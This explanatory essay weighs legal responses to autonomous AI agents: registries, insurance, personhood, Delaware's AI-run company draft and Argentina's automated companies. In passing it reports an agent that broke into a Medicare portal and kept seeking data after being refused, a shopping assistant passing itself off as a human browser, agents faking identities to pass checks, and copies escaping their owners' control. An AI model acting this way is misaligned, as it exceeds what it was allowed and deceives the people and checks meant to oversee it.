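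Estonia has come closer to a legal register of agents. On 12 November 2026 its cabinet approved a bill that would let people register a unique "agent code" for software that acts on their behalf, linking the agent to a person in a shared register (Teige, 2026, *Estonia's Code for AI*). Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that ministers had already narrowed the plan. It originally covered companies and allowed several agents per person, but would now start with one agent for each individual.

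Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of objections to the draft. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, warned that registration alone wouldn't make an agent secure and that it would also need authentication and signatures about as strong as those of a national ID card. Liina Vahtras, the economy minister, said the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name and would not give agents identities of their own. *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) similarly describes the plan as a modest extension of systems Estonians already use to delegate authority.

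A bank could use the Estonian code to tell that a customer's assistant, not the customer, had made a payment. The code wouldn't reach an agent whose owner never registered it.

### Agents that never register

Nobody can force an ownerless agent to register, so the proposals put pressure on the businesses it needs. Rajagopalan compares an unregistered agent to a stateless ship, calling it "presumptively unlawful", and says every compliant provider may refuse to serve it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) want to require agents to present credentials and businesses to check them. Cowen and Pearson would start with computing power, because an agent can't run without it. They also suggest that anyone who deals with an unregistered agent could become liable for what it does.

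A right to refuse service would probably change little by itself, because a hosting company makes money by accepting customers. Large cloud companies and payment firms would refuse if the penalty were bigger than the profit, and many payment firms already have to check who their customers are. Small hosts in countries without such a law could advertise that they ask no questions. An agent also needs only one host. If each host has a probability c of refusing it, and the agent applies to n hosts that decide independently, its chance of finding at least one that accepts is

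1 − cⁿ.

An agent that submits 50 applications, each with a 95% chance of refusal, has about a 92% chance of being accepted at least once. If the chance of refusal is 99%, it still has about a 39% chance.

A ship can operate outside the system for years. The US Treasury sanctioned an oil tanker in 2022, but it was renamed the *Skipper* and kept carrying oil until American forces seized it off Venezuela in December 2025. Guyana then said the ship had been falsely flying the Guyanese flag. An agent could be harder to find, because it could run on an old computer in somebody's garage, while the tanker was more than 300 metres long and had to load at a port.

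Broughel replies that every regulatory system misses some offenders. Banks must identify their customers, and criminals still open accounts with forged papers or shell companies, but nobody proposes to abolish the checks. Such rules should be judged by whether they improve behaviour at the margin. Rajagopalan argues that operating outside the system costs more as more providers comply. Suppose an unregistered agent earns $2,000 a month and spends $1,500. Even if nobody has found it, it can no longer pay its bills once the remaining hosts charge it an extra $600 a month.

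Cowen and Pearson concede that registration would mostly catch agents that were already fairly law-abiding. This weakens the case for registration less than it seems to, because an agent can become ownerless without trying to evade anyone. The caterer's agent isn't planning to hide, so if its host and the ice supplier refuse to serve it, it will probably just stop.

Deliberate evaders can steal another agent's credentials or invent a principal. The American Arbitration Association warns that agents can create false identities on a large scale and pass verification checks with generated documents. Even a long-established registry may check very little. The GAO reported in 2020 that the FAA largely relied on aircraft owners to certify their own eligibility. An agent could also pay a poor person to register it. The victim would then find a real defendant with no money, so the registry needs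 the insurance requirement as well. An insurer that will have to pay claims has a reason to ask why someone with no income wants cover for a trading agent.

Pressure on intermediaries can also harm lawful customers. Broughel cites Operation Choke Point, in which the US Justice Department, starting in 2013, pressed banks to drop lawful businesses such as payday lenders and gun dealers. Broughel thinks a rule for agents would be defensible if legislators stated it openly and aimed it at conduct that nobody defends.

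### Copies, mergers and fresh starts

A ship's identification number works because it belongs to one hull. An agent has no equivalent of a hull, and ten copies may all hold the same signing key. A signature would then not show which copy placed an order, but it would still lead to the principal, who has the money. This is a good reason to attach the identifier to the principal. The FAA does this for recreational drone pilots, who pay $5 for a three-year registration that covers all their drones.

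If one copy escapes the principal's control, the principal should be able to cancel the key and give new ones to the other nine. The law could encourage this by limiting the principal's liability for whatever happens after a prompt report, as it does with stolen bank cards. A principal who never reported the loss would stay liable.

Changes to the agent are harder to handle. Hadfield and colleagues say a protocol must track an agent's genealogy and permissions, whether the agent lasts 20 milliseconds or 20 years. If two companies' agents merge, or cooperate without anyone telling them to, even a complete genealogy won't show who should pay. Srinivasan (2026) wants each agent in a chain to be traceable to a specific developer, and suggests that legislators choose among three rules for sharing liability: make every developer liable for the whole loss, divide the loss by fault, or presume that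 the developer of the agent that directed the others is mainly responsible.

A principal may also register again under a new identity to escape a bad record. Trucking regulators call companies that do this "chameleon carriers". In 2012 the GAO reported that 18% of new applicants with signs of being chameleon carriers had later been in severe crashes, compared with 6% of other new applicants. Numbering every truck and requiring insurance didn't stop companies from doing this, so an agent registry will have the same problem, probably on a larger scale, since an agent can change identity more easily than a trucking company can. Cowen and Pearson see a similar danger for insurers, who base their prices on a history of losses that the agent could leave behind. An insurer could respond by basing its price on the principal's whole history, or by charging newcomers more until they had a record.

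### Privacy

Tyler Brennan, who ran a business for drone racers, made the privacy argument in court, claiming that remote ID for drones amounted to unconstitutional tracking. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Washington rejected his challenge, largely because people fly drones in public, where anyone can see them. That reasoning doesn't transfer well to AI agents, which do private tasks such as reading their users' email, looking up symptoms and applying for loans. Flanagan asks what identifying an agent implies for the person it acts for.

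Hadfield and colleagues respond by keeping names in escrow and limiting what the registry collects. This protects users from the websites their agents visit, but less well from a government that makes disclosure too easy or a thief who breaks into the registry. The rules on who can open the records therefore matter as much as the cryptography.

Registration would also affect people without agents. An unregistered agent can pretend to be human, as Perplexity's shopping assistant in effect did when it used the same label as Google's Chrome browser. Websites that can't tell the difference may ask everyone to prove they are human. A legislature could reduce this burden by requiring checks only for large payments and for services such as renting powerful computers, where many companies already ask for identification.

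### Small developers and the price of cover

A large company can register thousands of agents and hardly notice the cost. A hobbyist who runs an OpenClaw assistant at home may spend $20 a month on it. If that hobbyist needed a $50,000 surety bond at 3% a year, the bond would cost $1,500 a year, more than six times as much as the assistant. Many hobbyists would give up or ignore the law.

Rajagopalan would match the financial backing to what the agent may do, and Werbach would require a bond only for full registration. An agent that only summarises email might need no cover. The FAA similarly exempts recreational drones under 250 grams from registration. But a threshold for agents should count everything one principal runs, or a trader could split one dangerous agent into a thousand that each fall just below it.

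Insurance spreads the cost of accidents better than individual bonds do, provided that the accidents are independent. Suppose one agent in 10,000 causes a $300,000 loss each year. Cover would cost about $30 an agent, plus the insurer's expenses and profit, and an insurer with a million agents would pay about $30 million a year in claims. But many agents rely on the same few models. If a faulty update made 1% of the agents cause such a loss in the same week, claims would come to $3 billion, 100 times the expected annual total. Few insurers would sell unlimited cover against that risk, so a compulsory scheme would need a cap on each policy, and perhaps a government guarantee above it.

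Insurers are still deciding how to treat AI risks. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies, while some insurers at Lloyd's of London sell cover specifically for losses from AI errors. If a legislature made insurance compulsory before enough insurers were willing to offer it, it would in effect ban many agents.

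Even then, agents that nobody had registered or insured would harm some people. Britain handles the equivalent problem with cars through the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which is funded by every motor insurer and compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers, including hit-and-run victims like Bianca Cameron. A similar levy of $5 a year on each of 10 million registered agents would raise $50 million a year, enough to cover about 166 losses of $300,000. Responsible owners would reasonably complain about paying for harm done by other people's agents, although careful British drivers already pay for uninsured drivers in this way.

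## Would it help to make the agent, or a company it runs, a legal person?

A registry connects an agent to a human or a company that has to pay for what the agent does. Some scholars and legislators would instead have the law deal with the agent itself, or with a company the agent runs, so that a victim has someone to sue even when no human was at fault. They have proposed three ways to do this: give the agent legal duties but no rights, make it a legal person that can own money and be sued, or leave it as property and put it in charge of a company, which is already a legal person.

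### Duties without rights

Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents should have legal duties without legal rights. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that break the law whenever their users tell them to. A human employee might refuse such an order for fear of prison, but that threat doesn't deter software. They want developers to build agents that refuse to break the law even when the user insists. The law would place duties directly on these agents, making them "legal actors" but not legal persons.

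This could help the bookseller whose basement flooded, who couldn't rely on respondeat superior because software has no legal duties to breach. A statute could require agents to take as much care as a reasonable human buyer would, and make the restaurant liable for any breach. The bookseller would then not have to prove that anyone at the restaurant was careless. But a legislature could get the same result by making deployers liable whenever their software does something that would be negligent if a human did it, so a duty on the agent adds something only if it changes how the agent behaves.

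That depends on training, which is imperfect. An agent that tries to obey the law can still break it if it misunderstands its situation. This could happen in a test like Anthropic's, where systems that were supposed to be simulated were real.

### Personhood for the agent

Brensing would go further and make the agent itself a legal person. In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, and the Commission never proposed it.

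If an agent were a legal person, it could own the coins in its wallet, and a court could take them to pay a judgment without first working out whose they were. But the victim would get no more money than from an action in rem, which is a suit against the wallet itself. Personhood could also slow enforcement, because American courts have given corporations many constitutional rights, including due process, and an agent with similar rights could hire a lawyer to fight the seizure.

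Desai and Riedl argue that AI agents don't need personhood and shouldn't get it, however much they resemble human agents, because humans are responsible for what AI agents do. In the ice case, personhood could hurt the victim. If the purchasing agent were a person, the restaurant could ask a jury to assign it 60% of the fault. If the jury agreed and the agent had no money, the bookseller would lose $24,000 of the $40,000 in a state where each defendant pays only its own share.

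Their argument is strongest when there is a human to hold responsible, as there nearly always is today. Idaho and Utah have already passed laws against legal personhood for AI, and a similar law has been proposed in Ohio.

### Companies with no humans in them

A company can already let software make most of its decisions. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, an experimental shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026. An AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff, though the shop still has humans behind it.

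In 2014 Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued that existing law may allow a company to run without any humans. Someone forms a limited liability company (LLC) and becomes its only member, or owner. That person writes an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company, requiring it to do whatever a particular program decides, and then resigns as a member. State laws usually dissolve an LLC that has no members for some period, often 90 days. But Bayern argued that, under a model statute several states have adopted, the operating agreement can override this rule. The company would continue under the control of software, with its own property and the right to sue. In case a court rejected that reading, Bayern suggested setting up two companies that own each other.

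*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) notes that an essay Nay co-wrote for *Science* in 2023 also found nothing in several states' laws that clearly prevents this. No court seems to have decided the question. Critics such as the lawyer Matthew Scherer doubt that judges would accept Bayern's reading, because legislators almost certainly never meant to allow ownerless companies.

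Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, thought Bayern was right and found the result alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki predicted that companies controlled by software would do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human to imprison is an advantage. A company would also give the software a respectable name to trade under. LoPucki doubted that governments could stop this, because they often don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company can move to another state to avoid strict rules. States also compete for registration fees, so they have little reason to be strict.

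LoPucki's argument gained some support in March 2025, when the US Treasury exempted American companies from a federal duty to report their real owners. But his prediction about crime remains largely untested, and criminals can already hide behind ordinary shell companies with a human in charge.

### How the A-corp is meant to work

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib want companies run by software to have owners whom the law can find. In *How to Count AIs*, they propose the "A-corp", or algorithmic corporation, which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. They summarise the proposal in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

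The A-corp is supposed to identify two things, one of which is the human behind an agent ("thin identity"). To form an A-corp, its founders must disclose the humans who ultimately own it, and a public register shows any later change. The government also issues the company a digital key, which its agents use to identify themselves and to spend its money. If an A-corp had ordered the five tonnes of ice, the supplier's records would show which company's key had approved the order, and the register would show who owned that company.

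Shareholders normally aren't liable for a corporation's debts, so the bookseller would still have to collect from the A-corp even after learning the owner's name. The name would help mainly if the owner had committed fraud or been personally careless.

"Thick identity" means knowing which agent, or group of agents, acts as a unit with its own goals. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue that the law needs this because punishing one agent does nothing to deter another. They rely on agents needing resources, above all computing power, whatever their goals are, so officials don't have to work out where one agent ends and the next begins. An agent that holds an A-corp's key controls the money that pays for its computing. If it lends the key to a careless copy and the copy floods a basement, the A-corp has to pay, which leaves less money for the agent's goals. The agent therefore has a reason to give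 copies narrow permissions and watch them. A-corps whose agents work against each other will run out of money and dissolve, so the survivors should be groups of agents with stable, shared goals.

This is a clever solution to the problem of copies, but it assumes that the agent plans ahead. An agent that exists for 20 seconds to buy ice loses nothing if its company goes bankrupt next month. Selection by bankruptcy is also harsh, because somebody outside the company usually suffers the loss that bankrupts it.

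Arbel, Goldstein and Salib compare the agent to a Walmart employee. When an employee goes rogue, the law holds the employee liable, but not Walmart's shareholders. However, Walmart itself usually has to pay as well, and it has billions of dollars, while an A-corp might have very little.

### Delaware's draft bill

More than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 companies have their legal home in Delaware, so its company law matters well beyond the state. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would create a type of company called an "Artificial Intelligence Company" (AIC), managed by an AI agent. AICs would at first exist only in a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised 30-month trial. A committee chaired by Delaware's Secretary of State would choose the participants and could exempt them from particular state rules. An AIC could pursue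 any lawful purpose except banking.

Every AIC must have exactly one member, which can be a human or a Delaware business, although only businesses can apply to join the trial. The company's founding certificate names the member, and the member designates a human representative. A member that dies, dissolves or goes bankrupt stops being the member, and an AIC with no member is dissolved. These rules would prevent an AIC from being the kind of ownerless company Bayern describes. One AIC can't be the member of another, but an ordinary LLC owned by an AIC apparently could be, which would let one AIC own another indirectly.

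The **registered agent** is a person or firm, not an AI agent, that accepts legal papers for the company. Ordinary Delaware companies need one too, but under the draft, an AIC's registered agent must also represent more than 50 companies that aren't AICs and keep a staffed office in Delaware. It forwards lawsuits to the AIC and to the member's human representative. If a claimant can't serve the registered agent, the Secretary of State accepts the papers instead. Claimants therefore wouldn't have to serve a lawsuit through a chat box, as the CFTC did with Ooki DAO.

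**Minimum capital.** An AIC must hold a minimum amount of cash or similar assets. The Secretary of State sets the amount, and the draft gives no figure. The AIC's total assets must also exceed its debts, including possible future ones, by more than that amount. It can't pay profits to its member if the payment would take it below either level.

Under the draft, courts would presume that the agent and the AIC know any fact the agent has stored or could derive from its training and abilities. They would also presume that the agent intended its own acts and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. The draft also makes the AI manager an agent of the AIC in the legal sense, so the law could attribute the manager's conduct to the company much as it does a human manager's.

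If an AIC's agent had broken into the Medicare portal, a claimant could have relied on these presumptions instead of having to look for a human who knew, as OpenAI's critics did. But the presumptions appear in the chapter on AICs, so a court might not apply them to crimes defined elsewhere in Delaware law, and they couldn't change the federal hacking statute. The word "presumed" suggests that the company could present evidence against them, though the draft doesn't explain what evidence would show that software didn't intend something.

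An applicant must swear that it has the technical ability to shut the agent down when the trial ends or officials order it to stop. If the official who runs the trial has reasonable grounds to believe that a participant is breaking the law or is about to, the official can immediately suspend the participant and order the AIC dissolved. The participant can appeal only to the committee. These powers are similar to the California DMV's power over a robotaxi permit, but the company has less protection.

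**The member's liability.** The member doesn't owe the AIC's debts. If the AIC had enough capital when the AI agent acted, a victim also can't hold the member liable just because the AIC was the member's tool or agent. But the member is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or for a "willful violation of law", which the draft defines to include violations the member should have known about. It is also liable if it let the AIC do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's stated purpose. A separate provision preserves any liability the member has under other law for its own conduct, so the bookseller could still argue that a restaurant was careless to let its AIC place orders of any size.

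The rules on capital may make the member's limited liability weaker than the drafters intended. The member must keep adding money so that the AIC's assets exceed its debts, and a creditor can enforce that obligation. Suppose an AIC with $50,000 causes a $300,000 loss. On a literal reading, the member must pay in at least $250,000 plus the minimum capital, and the victim can sue to compel payment. A court would probably hesitate to read the draft this way, because that would leave little of the limited liability that another section promises. The legislature should settle the question before anyone forms an AIC.

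The rules would do less for outsiders than for those who deal with an AIC. Before dealing with another business, an AIC would have to disclose its member's contact details, its registration number and how to complain. The ice supplier would know who it was dealing with, but the bookseller next door would have to find out from the supplier. Documents that participants give the regulator would also be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law, so the public might not learn that an AIC had caused similar accidents before.

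As of 19 November 2026, nobody had introduced the bill in the General Assembly, according to Quinn. Spotlight Delaware reported that legislators would probably consider it in 2027. To pass, it needs the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax.

### Argentina's automated companies

President Javier Milei's government sent a broader bill to the Argentine Congress on 29 May 2026. It would replace a 1972 companies law, according to *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026). Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, is the bill's main promoter.

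*Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA* (Abel, 2026) quotes the bill's definition of an "automated company" as one that does its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for its ordinary operation. It can take any of the usual company forms, but it must declare in its charter that it is automated and include "Automatizada" in its name. The company is liable, with its own assets, for harm that its agents cause.

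The bill would also recognise companies organised as DAOs, which could be wholly or partly autonomous. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, reports that even these companies would need two humans, according to legal analyses of the draft. A legal representative would sign whatever requires a person's signature, and a promoter would set the company up and have unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. A court would therefore have somebody to contact. But the promoter's liability seems to cover only the debts of setting the company up, so it might not help someone the company harmed years later.

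Sturzenegger told the Senate in June that there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe than others (Ybarra, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, 2026). Many senators and invited experts were unconvinced, and in August the government changed its position. Patricia Bullrich, who leads its bloc in the Senate, said automated companies would need a responsible person, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). That person could be a human or a legal entity with enough expertise to control automated systems.

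If the bill's final wording allows the responsible "person" to be another company, that company's owners could give it no money, and the victim would have two empty companies to sue. The bill was still in committee when Abel wrote on 2 October, and there seems to be no report of a vote since.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib like the rule that the company pays for harm its agents cause, but they think the rest of the bill does too little. A victim has to know which company's agent acted before suing, and the bill creates no keys or ownership disclosures to help identify the company. They see the "Automatizada" requirement as a label that provides no control.

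### A shield for the owners

The most common objection to these companies is that humans would keep the profits and leave the losses to others. James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October 2026 to ask for documents about the state's plan. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Comer's inquiry could lead to federal limits on such state programmes. It also cites Berkeley law professor Andrew Baker, who considers the liability shield too generous and poorly justified.

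John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the lawyer who drafted most of the Delaware bill, told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield is the incentive to take part and that it works as in any LLC. That is fair as far as the owner is concerned, since a restaurant owner can already get limited liability by putting an AI agent inside an ordinary LLC. But the ordinary LLC comes with no minimum capital or presumption of intent, so on paper an AIC may be a better defendant.

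But an ordinary company usually has human managers, and a manager who commits a tort is personally liable for it. In an AIC the manager is software, so the victim has one fewer person to sue. And if the ordinary LLC is cheaper and protects its owner almost as well, careless owners will presumably choose it, leaving the AIC to people who would have behaved responsibly anyway.

Delaware's motives have also drawn criticism. Patibanda-Sanchez, the Secretary of State, would run the trial, and Nay's company, Norm Ai, sells compliance software for AI and leads the partnership developing the framework. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the two wrote the article presenting the plan. Company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of Delaware's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told a public meeting that a new type of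 company would be a big help. This is the competition for fees that LoPucki warned about. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez reply that if no American state lets such companies register under supervision, they will move offshore, where no court can reach them. The risk is real, but any state could use the same argument to justify weaker rules than its neighbours have.

### Empty companies

A company with little money protects victims poorly and also gives its owner little reason to prevent accidents. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a safeguard costs $2,000 a year and removes a 5% annual risk of a $300,000 loss. It is clearly worth buying, since it prevents an average of $15,000 in losses a year. But an owner who can lose only the company's capital, K, will buy it only if

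0.05 × K > $2,000,

which means a K of more than $40,000. With $20,000 in the company, the owner saves money by taking the risk.

Minimum capital can therefore help even when it is much smaller than the possible loss. Capital of $45,000 would be enough to make the owner buy this safeguard, although it would repay only 15% of the loss if an accident happened anyway. A single figure for every AIC would be too low for a trading agent and needlessly high for one that sells birthday cards. The Delaware draft partly deals with this by also requiring "sufficient capital" for the company's business, but somebody has to check that the capital is sufficient before an accident happens.

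### Would a fine deter software?

Taking money from a company run by an AI agent could prevent harm in three ways. The agent might foresee the penalty and avoid it. The agent might have less computing power afterwards, and so do less. Or the human owner might lose money and fix or replace the agent.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib rely mainly on the agent's ability to foresee penalties. Current agents can take a penalty into account if they know about it and are instructed to protect the company's money. It's much less certain that they will do so when avoiding the penalty conflicts with their task. The Medicare agent, for example, kept looking for data after one government body had refused it. The agent also won't learn from a sanction through changes to the model's weights unless somebody retrains it, although it might read about the penalty in its own records.

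Having less money limits what an agent can do, whatever the agent thinks. But this takes longer to affect a rich agent, and it stops useful work along with harmful work.

The owner's reaction is probably the most dependable of the three. Waymo's engineers changed the behaviour of thousands of cars because people at the company wanted to keep operating. An AIC's member with enough money at stake would have a similar reason to act. This is a good argument for requiring an owner, as Delaware and the A-corp both do, and against companies like Bayern's.

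### Harari's warning

Milei and Sturzenegger defended the Argentine bill in the *Financial Times* in June. They compared it to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602, which they credit with introducing the limited liability company. The historian Yuval Noah Harari attacked the idea days later, arguing, in Arbel, Goldstein and Salib's summary, that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems.

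Harari worries that a company run by software could acquire too much power even if it paid every judgment on time. It could buy land, newspapers and other companies, and it would never retire. In the United States it might also spend money on elections, since the Supreme Court held in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) that the government can't ban independent political spending by corporations. The Court stressed that corporations are associations of citizens, so a legislature could argue that it may treat a company with no humans in it differently.

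Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that agents are entering these systems anyway, and that it is better if they do so under registered names, with assets a court can seize. That answers the concern about anonymity, but a well-documented company can still be too powerful. A legislature could limit what such companies may own, or bar them from political spending and media ownership. The Delaware draft prohibits only banking, though the danger is low for now because the trial is small and short. The concern is more serious for Argentina's DAOs, which according to Stanciuc could have no shareholders, so that no human would be entitled to the profits or able to sell the company.

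### Agents that never incorporate

Someone has to form each of these companies, so an agent that is already running without an operator would not get one automatically. Under the Delaware draft, the future member must sign the founding certificate, and software can't be the member. The agent that kept ordering ice after the catering company dissolved would have nobody to sign for it.

If the caterer had put the agent in an AIC from the start, the bookseller would be better off. The caterer's dissolution would also have dissolved the AIC. A court could appoint a receiver, an official who takes control of a company's property, to collect its money and pay its debts. The caterer's unpaid contributions would remain due, although there might be nothing left to collect. Dissolution wouldn't switch off the software, but the receiver could close its accounts and tell the host to stop running it.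 Once a notice of the dissolution was published, the bookseller would have three years to sue.

| Proposal | Whose money pays the victim? | What happens if the human owner disappears? | Does it reach an agent with no company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties without rights | Whoever other law makes liable | The agent keeps its training | Yes, if someone trained it to obey |
| Personhood for the agent | The agent's | The victim can still sue the agent | Only if the law makes every agent a person |
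| Bayern's company | The company's | It is designed to continue | No |
| A-corp | The company's | Shares would presumably pass to heirs or creditors | No |
| Delaware AIC | The company's, and sometimes the member's | The company dissolves | No |
| Argentine automated company | The company's | Depends on the final bill | No |

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect market pressure to bring agents into A-corps, because people who deal with an agent outside one can't sue it. That matters little to a supplier who is paid in advance. They would also make registration compulsory in fields such as finance and healthcare, but how well this works depends on how well businesses check agents' credentials.

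Training an agent to follow the law has an advantage here, because the training stays in the model wherever the agent runs and whoever owns it. If the caterer's agent were trained this way, it might stop ordering ice when it learned that its owner had dissolved and that the deliveries were flooding a basement, and no court would have to find the agent first. But someone can remove the training from an open model, and victims would still need compensation for damage already done.
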